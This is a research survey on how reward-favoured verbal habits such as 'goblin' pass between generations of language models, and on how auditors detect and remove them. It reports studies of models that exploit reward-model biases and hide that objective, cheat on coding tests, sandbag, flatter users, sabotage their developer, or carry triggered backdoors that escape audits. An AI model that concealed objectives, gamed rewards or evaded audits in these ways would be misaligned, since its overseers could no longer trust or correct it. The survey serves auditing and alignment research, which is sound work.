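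Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning in any of the three models they tried. They found that a fully fine-tuned student can still learn some of the teacher's vector, but less strongly and less consistently. They think the process is general and that low-rank training makes it strong enough to change what the model says. The effect also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns training errors into weight changes. It appeared with Adam, which scales each weight's updates separately, but not with plain gradient descent.

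The two groups largely agree on what happens to open models, though Blank and colleagues report the effect in Llama 3.1 and Nief and colleagues found none there. They disagree on why it happens. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the strongest of the original results can't settle that question. To tell whether a commercial model inherited a habit this way, one would need to know whether its developer used low-rank training, which developers rarely publish.

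The effect also takes a lot of data. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of separately generated examples.

### Ten generations of owls

Cloud, Nief and Blank and their colleagues each studied a single step from teacher to student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) traced a preference for owls through ten steps. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 short examples about owls, using a different random seed for each. Each teacher wrote 30,000 continuations of number lists, and a filter kept only digits and punctuation. A new copy of the original model was trained on the filtered lists, then wrote lists to train the next copy, and so on. Because every student started from the original weights, the preference could pass only through the numbers.

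The researchers asked each generation 20 questions that invited it to choose an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. They also built a probe for the owl preference. They averaged each teacher's activations on a separate set of questions and subtracted the original model's to get a direction, then measured how far each student's activations had moved from the original model's along it. They scored each lineage with the direction from the other two lineages' teachers, so that nothing in the probe came from the models it was measuring.

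| Generation | Answers that mention an owl | Probe score, as a share of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% | about 75% |
| 10 | 21.1% | about 57% |

The original model didn't mention owls in any of 300 answers. After the first step, the owl rate fell by about 10% per generation on average, which is what the reuse formula gives with s = 1, a negligible background and a = 0.9. At that pace the rate would halve every six or seven generations. But the decline slowed in later generations, and ten generations are too few to tell whether the rate would reach zero or level off.

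The result depended on the system prompt. Every student had learned under Qwen's default system prompt. The generation-ten students mentioned owls in 38 of 180 answers under that prompt, in none under an empty prompt, and in three under a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. The probe score stayed positive on all 20 questions under all three prompts, but with the empty prompt it was only about 30% of its value under the default. Nief and colleagues saw a similar dependence in single-step experiments. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time under its training prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Someone who tested a new model under a different system prompt from the one used in its training could easily miss an inherited habit.

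A positive probe score doesn't prove that the preference is still there. Another lineage, whose teacher passed on almost no usable data, failed to transmit the preference but still scored 15% to 18% of its teacher's score under the default prompt. Vo and colleagues therefore ran a stronger test. They took the difference in activations between each generation-ten student and the original model, and added it to the original model's activations as it wrote. With the empty system prompt, the original model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers. The same procedure produced no mentions of owls with the failed lineage or with a control lineage that never had the preference. So the students had kept a change that could produce mentions of owls without the default prompt. But the researchers measured that change with the default prompt in place, so the test doesn't show that the change is fully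 active in the students without that prompt.

The study's results apply to its three lineages and don't show what usually happens. The researchers chose two of the lineages because their teachers' output passed the filter at high rates. Across eight teachers that differed only in random seed, the share of number lists that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, though all eight always mentioned owls when tested. The teacher with the lowest pass rate left only 444 examples. When the researchers cut a successful teacher's data to that size, its student mentioned owls in 3.9% of answers instead of 36.7%, close to the original model's 2.5% on those questions. Vo and colleagues trained all three lineages with LoRA at rank 16, so the dispute over low-rank training applies to these results too.

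### A trait in the judge's scores

When an earlier model only scores a new model's outputs, it gives the new model no text to imitate. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge's scores alone could pass on a trait. Two small student models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge scored each list by how probable the judge found it. The judge was a copy of the student's own base model that either had a system prompt about loving an animal, such as elephants, or had been fine-tuned to prefer that animal. RL then rewarded each list according to how its score compared with those of seven others written for the same prompt.

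Any judge would change the student's preferences somewhat, so Kim and Choi ran the training in pairs. Both runs began with the same weights and prompts, but one judge favoured elephants and the other favoured another animal, such as tigers. After 80 training steps, they compared the probabilities each student assigned to the two animals' names as answers to questions about its preferences.

Kim and Choi used two student models, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, which gave 48 combinations. They excluded two because the starting model broke the rules for the lists too often. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference moved towards the judge's animal at a 5% false-discovery rate, which means about one in 20 such findings should be a false alarm. One more combination narrowly missed that threshold.

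The effects were very small, typically changing the relative probability of the two names by a factor of about 1.07. The students' written answers mostly didn't change. When Kim and Choi sampled answers, the choice of animal shifted in two of the twelve cells, which is weak evidence given how many cells they sampled.

The scores carried the trait through accidental features of the lists. A judge that favoured an animal gave slightly higher scores to invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, and in the number lists the size of the numbers affected the scores. To check the cause, Kim and Choi gave both runs of a pair the average of the two judges' scores, which removed only the difference between the judges. The transfer disappeared in both settings where they tried this. They also detected no transfer when the judge was a different model from the student, although these judges'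 scores showed the same kind of bias.

They then replaced the animals with manners, such as rude or polite. In six of the 12 cells, the student's preference had clearly moved by the end of training, but in two of those six it moved away from the judge's. The student's implied choice between the two manners moved with the judge's by at most one percentage point.

For preference data, the paper cites earlier research in which a judge's labels on a student's own responses also carried the judge's traits. Those experiments first subtracted a neutral judge's scores. Kim and Choi estimate that this step would remove at least 96% of a judge's effect in their own design. Ordinary preference data does not have these scores subtracted, so the trait would have to compete with the annotator's other preferences.

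### How far these traits resemble a rewarded word

A word like "goblin" can pass to later models without a hidden channel, because it appears in the responses that developers reuse and a judge can score it directly. The bias towards invented words with the right letters is therefore a poor guide to how strongly an earlier model would favour a word it overuses when judging a new model's answers. Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models' scores correlate with how typical a response is of one model's writing is closer to that case.

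Subliminal learning matters more for the text that remains after a developer filters the word out. In principle, that text could still pass a fondness for goblins to a model with the same base. The experiments suggest that this would require low-rank training, many examples and a matching system prompt, and the effect may be weak even then.

The artificial traits were also much stronger than a typical tic. Vo and colleagues' teacher models mentioned owls every time a question invited them to name an animal, and Roe and colleagues' models showed their traits in the tone of whole responses. A tic may appear in one response in thousands, and only in metaphors. Asking a model about its favourite animal may not reveal such a tic, just as the LessWrong questions did not reveal GPT-5.5's goblins.

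A rare habit can also disappear by chance. Suppose developers reuse 100,000 responses from a model that uses a word in 2 of every 100,000. The reused set will contain two examples on average, but about 13% of such sets will contain none. A model trained on one of those sets would learn nothing about the word from that data, whatever the amplification. This could hardly happen to a trait that appears in every example, so a lineage of models may be more likely to lose a rare word than the owl and optimism experiments suggest.

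## Looking for the habit inside the model

A model can have a habit of using a word even if that word never appears in the responses an investigator collects. If the investigator has the model's weights, they can read the probability it gives to "goblin" at every point in a response, including points where the software picked another word. If that probability is 1% at one point in each response, the investigator can see it in the first response, whereas the word itself would appear in only about one response in 100.

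Activations can also show what accompanies the word, such as a playful style, and whether any trace remains when the word is absent, as the owl probe did.

| Method | What the investigator does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Persona vector | Measures how far a response's activations lean towards a trait | The weights, and responses with and without the trait |
| Sparse autoencoder | Splits activations into features and reads the active ones | The weights, and an autoencoder trained on that model or a close relative |
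| Comparison with the base model | Subtracts one model's activations from the other's | The weights of both models |
| Self-report | Asks the model about its own habits | Only a chat window, though some versions require fine-tuning |

Building a persona vector requires examples of a trait, so researchers can use one only to test for habits they already suspect. The other methods can find habits that nobody had thought to look for.

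### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues described the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To build a vector for playfulness, an investigator would:

1. Collect two sets of responses to the same questions, one playful and one plain.
2. Record the activations at one layer for every response and average them within each set.
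3. Subtract the plain average from the playful average. The result is the persona vector.
4. Project the activations of a new response onto the vector, by multiplying the two lists item by item, adding up the products and dividing by the vector's length.

In an invented example with three activations instead of the thousands in a real model, the playful average is (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and the plain average is (0.3, 0.2, −0.4). The persona vector is (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has a length of 1. A new response with activations (0.5, 1.0, 0.3) scores

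0.5 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54

The playful average scores 0.86 and the plain one −0.14, so the new response is about two-thirds of the way from plain to playful. The new response's large second number has no effect, because the two sets didn't differ in that number.

The vector captures every difference between the two sets of responses, including unintended ones. If the playful responses are also longer, a long and serious response will score as slightly playful. Similarly, a vector made from responses with and without "goblin" would mix the word with the tone around it. To learn whether goblins accompany a playful character, an investigator should build the vector from responses that mention no creatures.

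*The Persona Hierarchy Model* takes its measurements before the model writes anything, so its vectors can't show whether a particular response was in character.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any one token. If h is the list of activations, the network calculates the features f and then a rebuilt version of h:

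f = max(0, W × h + b)

rebuilt h = D × f + c

Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

(squared difference between h and rebuilt h) + λ × (sum of the features)

The first term makes the copy accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a rougher copy. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts in which it is most active. For example, just before the word "goblin" in a joke about a software fault, the active features might be labelled "computer bugs", "fairy-tale creatures" and "joking tone".

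A feature's label only summarizes the examples someone read, and a feature can be active on several unrelated subjects. There may also be no separate feature for a particular habit.

### The hidden-objectives audit

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams had several techniques available, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits their success to inspecting the features of sparse autoencoders.

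Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model by training Llama 3.3 70B in three stages, and released it with its training data.

In the replication, researchers first fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for responses that end with a film recommendation. They then sampled several responses to each prompt, scored each by how many of the relevant biases it exploited, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the high-scoring ones. They removed every example in which any of five held-out biases was relevant. Finally, they had another model try to make the trained one reveal its objective, and used DPO again to favour the responses that concealed it. After training on the documents, the original project used reinforcement learning,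 whereas the replication used only DPO.

The second stage also made the model exploit the five held-out biases more often. The documents had described these biases, but no preference pair had favoured them. Training on the other biases apparently strengthened something that all the biases shared. A similar link might explain why GPT-5.5 overused raccoons and pigeons as well as goblins, although the Nerdy reward may simply have favoured all three.

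The researchers then tried two indirect ways of getting the model to reveal its objective. They had it write the user's next message instead of its own, and they had it continue a passage about an assistant with strange habits. In the original audit, these methods revealed information about the reward-model biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. Both almost always failed on the replicated model after it had gone through the third stage.

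The researchers found a more promising clue using a sparse autoencoder that the company Goodfire had already trained on Llama 3.3 70B. They summed each feature's activation at the token that opens the model's turn across all the prompts in their DPO data, then examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by adding needless decimal places, quoting a country's population or urging the user to vote. It was also active on the documents that described the biases.

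But in the original Llama model, the same feature was active mostly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and sometimes on text about machine learning. An auditor who didn't know what the researchers had planted might have taken the feature for a chemistry feature and moved on. The researchers did not use the feature in an audit and say they are unsure whether it would have helped.

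### Audits by AI agents

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to do it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data solved the hidden-objectives audit in 13% of runs. Single agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, and running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to success. These rates may be too high, because the researchers also developed the agents on this audit.

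Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal the behaviour, and an audit is easier when the model doesn't hide anything.

AuditBench tests agents on a wider range of behaviours. Its 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B, cover 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, becoming peppier over a conversation and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and combined each method with two kinds of training that taught the model not to admit the behaviour.

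An agent investigates a model, then makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them is right. The table gives average success rates for agents with ordinary chat plus one extra tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering with an "honesty" vector | 22.3% |
| Varied prompts, with the start of the reply fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| Varied prompts, with the model writing the user's message | 53.2% |
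| Varied prompts, with the model continuing plain text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second language model writes the prompts. In principle, these tools don't need the weights, but many commercial chat services wouldn't allow the unusual formats.

Tools that read or change activations helped only with some models. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against admissions, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models given the stronger training against admissions, they lowered it by three to four points. Steering with the honesty vector often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which sent agents after false leads.

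Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average. They helped in one case, raising the agent's success on a model sceptical of AI regulation from one run in 16 to eight. Fixing the start of the reply with varied prompts succeeded in 15 of 16. In a model that cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder pointed to a directly relevant feature about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent still asked only generic questions about code.

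Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also found that chat alone was enough to reliably identify behaviours that appear in ordinary responses, such as flattery. A verbal tic is probably in the same category, so an auditor would seldom need activations to find one. AuditBench scores agents only on identifying the behaviour, whereas someone investigating a tic usually already knows what the behaviour is and wants to find its cause.

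### Comparing a model with its base

Comparing a model's activations before and after training isolates what the training changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens and averaged the differences over the texts.

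One way to turn an average difference into words is to use it as h in the earlier formula for a token's score, w · h. The highest-scoring tokens are those the fine-tuning pushed the model towards. Another way, which worked better in these experiments, is to insert the difference into a short prompt and read the model's next-token predictions. In a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the top ten tokens. When the difference was added to the model's activations while it wrote a joke about a barista, the joke included a "cat coffee".

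An AI agent that had these results and could ask five questions identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it in 39%, even with 50 questions.

These models had all learned from narrow data in which every example shared one theme. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. The effect also weakened when the researchers mixed in unrelated text, and with equal amounts of both, the agents' average grades no longer rose above the grade for naming the broad subject. A developer's reinforcement learning is much closer to the mixed case, since goblins would be a small part of it.

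To examine how much the training method matters, Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in open models of about a billion parameters. One quirk, mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military, is quite close to a verbal tic. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that every version showed it about equally often. In the most realistic version, they altered a small part of the preference data in the developer's own DPO stage. They also trained more models on responses from the first ones.

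They then tested each model with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often this method identified the right quirk.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Average success |
|---|---|
| All directly trained versions | 41.1% |
| Altered preference data in the developer's DPO stage | 10.8% |
| Learned from responses of a directly trained model | 16.3% |
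| Learned from responses of a DPO-trained model | 5.6% |

The rows with the lowest rates are the closest to how a real reward artifact forms and passes to later models. However, the students had a different base model from their teachers, whereas a company's successive releases may share one. Unlike Minder and colleagues, the researchers found that mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. It lowered the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and hardly changed it in four. Sparse autoencoders produced so little useful signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

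All the methods generally worked best with a reference model for comparison, and many commercial models have no obvious one. A developer can use the checkpoint saved before the suspect training stage. Even then, good results on planted quirks may not carry over to habits that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls this transfer "unclear".

### Asking the model

A model can sometimes describe a habit that nobody trained it to describe. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to prefer risky choices called themselves "risk-seeking" when asked. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) finds that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the narrowest possible kind, is enough to give a model this ability.

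Models describe their own habits unreliably, so Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained them to do it. They made hundreds of fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours, such as referring to tidal pools in any context. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the introspection adapter, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. An investigator can attach the adapter to a new fine-tuned version of the same model and ask about its habits.

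On AuditBench, agents with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool, but AuditBench reports 58.0% for its best tool, so the lead may be only one percentage point.

The adapter is more informative on the replicated hidden-objectives model. When asked 100 general questions, the model admitted to 16 of the 52 biases with the adapter and two without it. The model never said that it was trying to please a reward model. The adapter therefore revealed many of the biases but not their common cause, which an investigator of a reward artifact would most want to know.

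The adapter also produces many false reports, because it tends to make models claim some of the behaviours from its training even when they lack them. In one test, two models that were deliberately underperforming said so in 33.0% of responses, but models that were not doing this also claimed it in 15.8%. A single answer about goblins would therefore be weak evidence, and an investigator should ask a model without the habit the same questions.

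Better self-reports may not reflect self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), fine-tuning models to predict their own behaviour improved their self-reports on one benchmark. But predictions of their behaviour based only on how other models behaved also improved, because the fine-tuning had made the models more typical.

How openly a model expresses its habit may matter more than the questions an auditor asks. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted race, gender or age biases in clinical settings. An auditor without access to the models' internals identified a bias more often when the model expressed it more often (correlation 0.79).

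Models trained on text from after April 2026 may have OpenAI's account of the goblins in their training data. If one of them attributes its goblins to the Nerdy reward, it could be repeating that account, much as the replicated model could describe reward-model biases because it was trained on documents about them.

### A rewarded habit or an intended persona

None of these methods alone can show whether a habit is a reward artifact or part of an intended persona. Suppose two companies train the same model on the same data with the same reward, which favours goblins. One company wanted a goblin-loving character and the other didn't. The resulting models could have identical weights, so every measurement of their activations would be the same, yet only the second company's model has a reward artifact. The evidence of what each company wanted is in its documents, not in the model.

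Investigators can use activations to test whether the habit depends on the persona. They could build a playfulness vector from responses that don't mention creatures, then subtract it from the model's activations while it writes. For a hypothetical model that normally mentions goblins in 2% of responses, a drop to 0.1% would mean the habit depends heavily on the playful persona, while a drop to only 1.8% would mean the habit is largely separate.

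The first result fits both explanations, for the same reason that readers' ratings of style can't separate them. It could also come from general damage to the model's writing, so the investigator would need to subtract an unrelated vector of the same size and check that the rate stays near 2%. The second result would be evidence against an intended persona, unless the developer wanted a catchphrase regardless of character.

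Alternatively, the model may use the word because it expects graders to like it. OpenAI calls such behaviour reward-seeking and measures it by whether a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what graders prefer. In one example, a model was asked for a random odd number, saw a stray note indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. Because models can distrust claims in a prompt, OpenAI changes their beliefs by fine-tuning them on documents that present a chosen fact as true.

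A version of the test for goblins would use documents claiming that graders dislike creature metaphors. If the model then mentioned goblins much less often, the habit would depend partly on its beliefs about grading. A simple reward artifact would probably persist, since reinforcement learning can make a word more common without the model representing the reason. But a habit that came from an intended persona would probably persist too, so if mentions didn't fall, the test would not show which of the two was the cause.

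The most useful internal comparison is therefore between the checkpoints before and after a single training stage. If a persona vector shows that playfulness rose during that stage, but mentions of goblins rose much more than playfulness can explain, the developer can check whether any instruction or example asked for creatures. The developer can also rescore edited responses with that stage's reward. An outsider with only the finished model could find the same goblin direction in its activations and still not know whether anyone had wanted it.

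## Removing a habit and checking that it is gone

Once a developer knows what caused a habit, it can change the prompt, the training data or the reward. OpenAI did all three to address its models' goblin habit. A developer can also change how training uses the reward, which researchers have tested on small models.

| Repair | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to use the word | The prompt of one product | The habit returns wherever the instruction is missing |
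| Filtering the data | The examples later models learn from | The filter misses related words or discards useful examples |
| Removing or correcting the reward | The scores in later training | The habit stays in weights and data that already contain it |
| Persona-preserving regularization | How far training can change the model under its default prompt | The habit can remain under the training prompt |
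| Inoculation prompting | The prompts attached to the training examples | Similar prompts can bring the habit back |

### Telling the model not to

An instruction takes effect immediately and requires no training, but it does not change the model's weights, so GPT-5.5 kept mentioning creatures in products that lacked OpenAI's instruction not to.

An instruction against a habit can also fail while it is in the prompt. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, a Qwen3-4B model that had learned through RL to cheat on coding problems still cheated in 53.6% of solutions when a prompt told it not to. Nevan Wichers and colleagues, in their 2025 paper *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model on examples that praised users for correct maths answers, and it learned to agree with wrong ones too. They tried seven instructions warning that the user might be mistaken, and the best reduced the sycophancy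 only slightly.

A ban on a word is probably easier to follow than a ban on cheating, because the model can replace the word and keep the rest of the answer. But the model might replace one creature with another, which may be why OpenAI's ban covered "other animals or creatures" as well as those it named.

### Filtering the data

A filter can stop a habit from growing even if it misses many examples. In the earlier formula for reuse, the word becomes more common with each model when s × a is above 1, where s is the share of training data from the previous model and a is the amplification. A filter that removes a share c of the reused examples containing the word multiplies a by 1 − c. The table continues the invented case in which the word kept becoming more common, with s = 0.5, a = 2.2 and a background rate of 1 per 100,000 responses.

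| Share of examples with the word that the filter removes | Effective amplification | Long-run rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | keeps growing |
| 10% | 1.98 | 50 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 0.22 | 0.56 |

Removing half of the examples brings the word almost back to its background rate. Removing 90% makes it rarer than in the background text, so the model might avoid the word even in a fantasy story. The formula leaves out any later RL, which could raise the rate again if the reward still favours the word.

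Filtering out examples with an unwanted trait can weaken learning of the wanted trait when most of the useful examples contain both. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, studied six such cases, including one in which the model should learn to answer in French but not in capital letters. Only 5% of the examples showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one, and models trained on those alone learned much less of the wanted trait. Training for longer on the same few examples helped, but in some cases it made many responses too poor to score.

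Creature metaphors probably appear in a much smaller share of a developer's data. The developer could also rewrite the sentence with the goblin and keep the rest of the response, though a language model doing the rewriting might add its own habits.

Mixing in clean data is a poor substitute for filtering. Dubiński and colleagues found that when only 5% of the training data was insecure code, models still gave malicious answers to prompts that asked for a Python string. When they trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary chat examples, malicious answers fell to nearly zero on standard questions but were about ten times as common, at 0.41%, when the prompt resembled the code examples.

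### Removing or correcting the reward

Removing a reward stops a habit from growing, but it doesn't undo what the model has already learned. In the formula p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where p₀ is the starting model, a bonus of zero leaves the word's odds unchanged. The word therefore stays rare if the next round of training starts from a model without the habit, but stays common if the starting model already has it.

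In the earlier invented example, a bonus of 0.5 with β = 0.1 raised a word from 0.01% to 1.5% of responses. If training continued from that model without the bonus, the word would stay at 1.5%. Returning it to 0.01% would take a penalty of 0.5, or restarting from a checkpoint saved before the reward. A penalty of 0.7 would go too far, pushing the word down to about a seventh of its original rate. Similarly, when developers corrected reward models for favouring long answers, some of the models ended up favouring short ones.

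A developer also has to decide how much of the signal to remove. OpenAI had already withdrawn the Nerdy personality, so it lost little by dropping the signal that favoured goblins. A company that wanted to keep such a personality would have to correct the signal, for example by adding preference pairs of equally playful responses in which the one without the creature is preferred. Attempts to repair reward models in this way have had mixed results.

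### Persona-preserving regularization

A developer can also keep the reward and limit where its effects spread. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* proposes persona-preserving regularization, which adds a penalty when training changes the model's behaviour under its default prompt. In SFT, training minimises

task loss under the training prompt + average of KL(p₀, p) under the default prompt

Here p₀ is the starting model and p is the model in training. The usual KL penalty in RL applies under the training prompt, so it also limits the learning the developer wants. The penalty here lets the model change freely under the training prompt.

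The researchers tested the method on the goblin habit, using SFT examples under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". They also tried a simpler version, called replay, which mixes in responses that the starting model wrote under the default prompt. The table gives the share of responses that mentioned goblins.

| Model | Training | Under the training prompt | Average under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
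| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary SFT | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | With the penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | With replay | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary SFT | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With the penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With replay | 64.7% | 5.4% |

The penalty applied only under the default prompt, but the habit also became rare under prompts for personas such as a noir detective and a merchant. It did not become rarer under the training prompt. If the method worked as well on ChatGPT, it would have protected most users, but people who chose the Nerdy personality would still have seen goblins.

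In the RL experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B programming problems with a loophole that let it earn full reward by defining its own test function, without solving the problem. The penalty was 0.05 × KL(p, p₀), still under the default prompt. With the terms in this order, it penalises responses that the model now writes but rarely wrote before, such as a newly discovered cheat. The table gives averages over three training runs.

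| Training | Cheating under the programmer prompt | Cheating under a prompt that forbids it | Accuracy under the programmer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| RL without a penalty | 49.8% | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| RL with the usual KL penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.7% |
| RL with inoculation prompting | 42.7% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| RL with persona-preserving regularization | 0.2% | 0.0% | 44.2% |

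The usual penalty also stopped the cheating, but the model gained little accuracy. The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on cheating, because there were only 150 test problems and ordinary RL results varied by about six points between runs.

In RL, unlike in SFT, the regularization also removed the unwanted behaviour under the training prompt. The researchers suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try the cheat, so RL had little to reinforce, whereas SFT showed it the behaviour in every example. This result may not carry over to a verbal tic, because the model in the experiment never cheated before training, whereas ChatGPT already used "goblin" before GPT-5.1. A playful prompt would have produced some uses of the word for RL to reinforce. Nobody has published a test of the method on a word that a reward made common.

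The method also preserves whatever the starting model does under its default prompt, so a developer who applied it to a model that already overused "goblin" would keep that habit. All the tests used models with 4 or 8 billion parameters and low-rank fine-tuning.

Limiting a habit to certain prompts can make it harder to find. The researchers applied the penalty to a model trained to give harmful answers when the system prompt contained a random code. Under other prompts, the rate of harmful answers fell from 49.3% to 4.6%. With the code, it stayed at about 61%, so the model would have looked much safer to an auditor who didn't know the code.

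### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the prompts in the training data instead of the responses. The developer takes examples that show an unwanted trait, adds an instruction to show that trait to each prompt, trains on them as usual, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. To inoculate against goblins, a developer could add "Use goblins in your metaphors" to every example that mentions goblins. The model then learns to produce the trait mainly when prompted to.

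One explanation is that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. In SFT, each step raises the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. For example, if the model gives "goblin" a 2% chance at some point in a training example, 1 − p is 0.98. If the added prompt raises that chance to 90%, 1 − p falls to 0.10, and training changes the model's general use of the word much less.

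Daniel Tan and colleagues tested the method in another 2025 paper, *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French, and the model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish training examples, the model never answered those questions in Spanish. In other experiments, they added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to narrow training data such as insecure code. This greatly reduced the malicious answers that models give after such training, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

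Wichers and colleagues trained one model on programming solutions that were all written to pass only the visible test. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. Prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training generally worked better as inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. But small wording changes could matter a lot. One prompt, which told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, became much less effective when "Behave" was changed to "Respond".

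These results all come from SFT, and the method did much worse in the RL comparison above. Cheating under the default prompt averaged 23.3%, compared with 41.8% for ordinary RL, but varied widely between runs. The inoculation prompt explained the loophole to the model, which may have helped it cheat more often during training and so earn more reward for it. The method may still be useful to developers for a different purpose. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used it in training Claude Opus 4.6, and in Claude Mythos Preview as a backup against cheating that spreads into broader misbehaviour.

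The method has two other limits for verbal tics. The developer has to know about the habit before training, so the method could not have prevented the first goblins. The habit also remains in the model, and similar prompts can bring it out.

Dubiński and colleagues showed how loose the similarity can be. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that teaches it to answer as Hitler when a question uses a certain format, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of these models almost never claimed to be Hitler, whereas models trained without inoculation did so in 31% of answers. With the inoculation prompt, the inoculated models made the claim in nearly all answers. Some of them also made it under "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even under "Never adopt any unexpected characters". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026)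 likewise found that a negated version of the prompt often still brought out the unwanted behaviour.

Combining two repairs could backfire. If a developer inoculated a model with a request for goblins and then added a ban that named them, the ban might cue the model to mention goblins. No one has tested this with a word, and a ban that works in an ordinary model might also work in an inoculated one, but the effect is easy to check.

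Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced such leaks by attaching the inoculation prompt only to examples with the unwanted trait. They showed the model the clean 5% under varied ordinary prompts and repeated those examples until they made up a quarter of the training data. On average, the models leaked less of the unwanted trait than with plain inoculation and kept more of the wanted one. Mistaking unwanted examples for clean ones made the leaks much worse, while the opposite mistake had little effect. When a developer isn't sure whether a goblin belongs in an example, it is therefore safer to treat it as unwanted.

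Africa and Holmes replace the English inoculation prompt with a new token that users can't type, then remove the token before release. They tested this on a Qwen model trained to give dangerous sports advice. When they prompted it with the English description of the trait, 0.1% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 32% after inoculation with an English prompt. The method failed on sycophancy and harassment. It also does more than is needed for a verbal tic such as mentioning goblins, because the model should still talk about goblins when a user asks.

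### Checking the repair

The check after a repair should repeat the original count under the same settings, and then test for the habit in places where it could remain undetected.

The investigator should first count how often the word appears with and without any instruction that suppresses it. If the word is rare only with the instruction, the model still has the habit. A developer can make this comparison for every product, while outsiders can make it where they can remove the instruction, as in Codex.

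The next count should cover each persona separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word has disappeared everywhere except under one persona, where it still appears in 2% of responses. If that persona accounts for 2.5% of all responses, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about 50 from it, and there is a 36% chance that none would contain the word. Collecting 2,000 responses from each persona would almost certainly reveal it. If the word never appeared in one of those sets, its rate under that persona would probably be below 0.15%.

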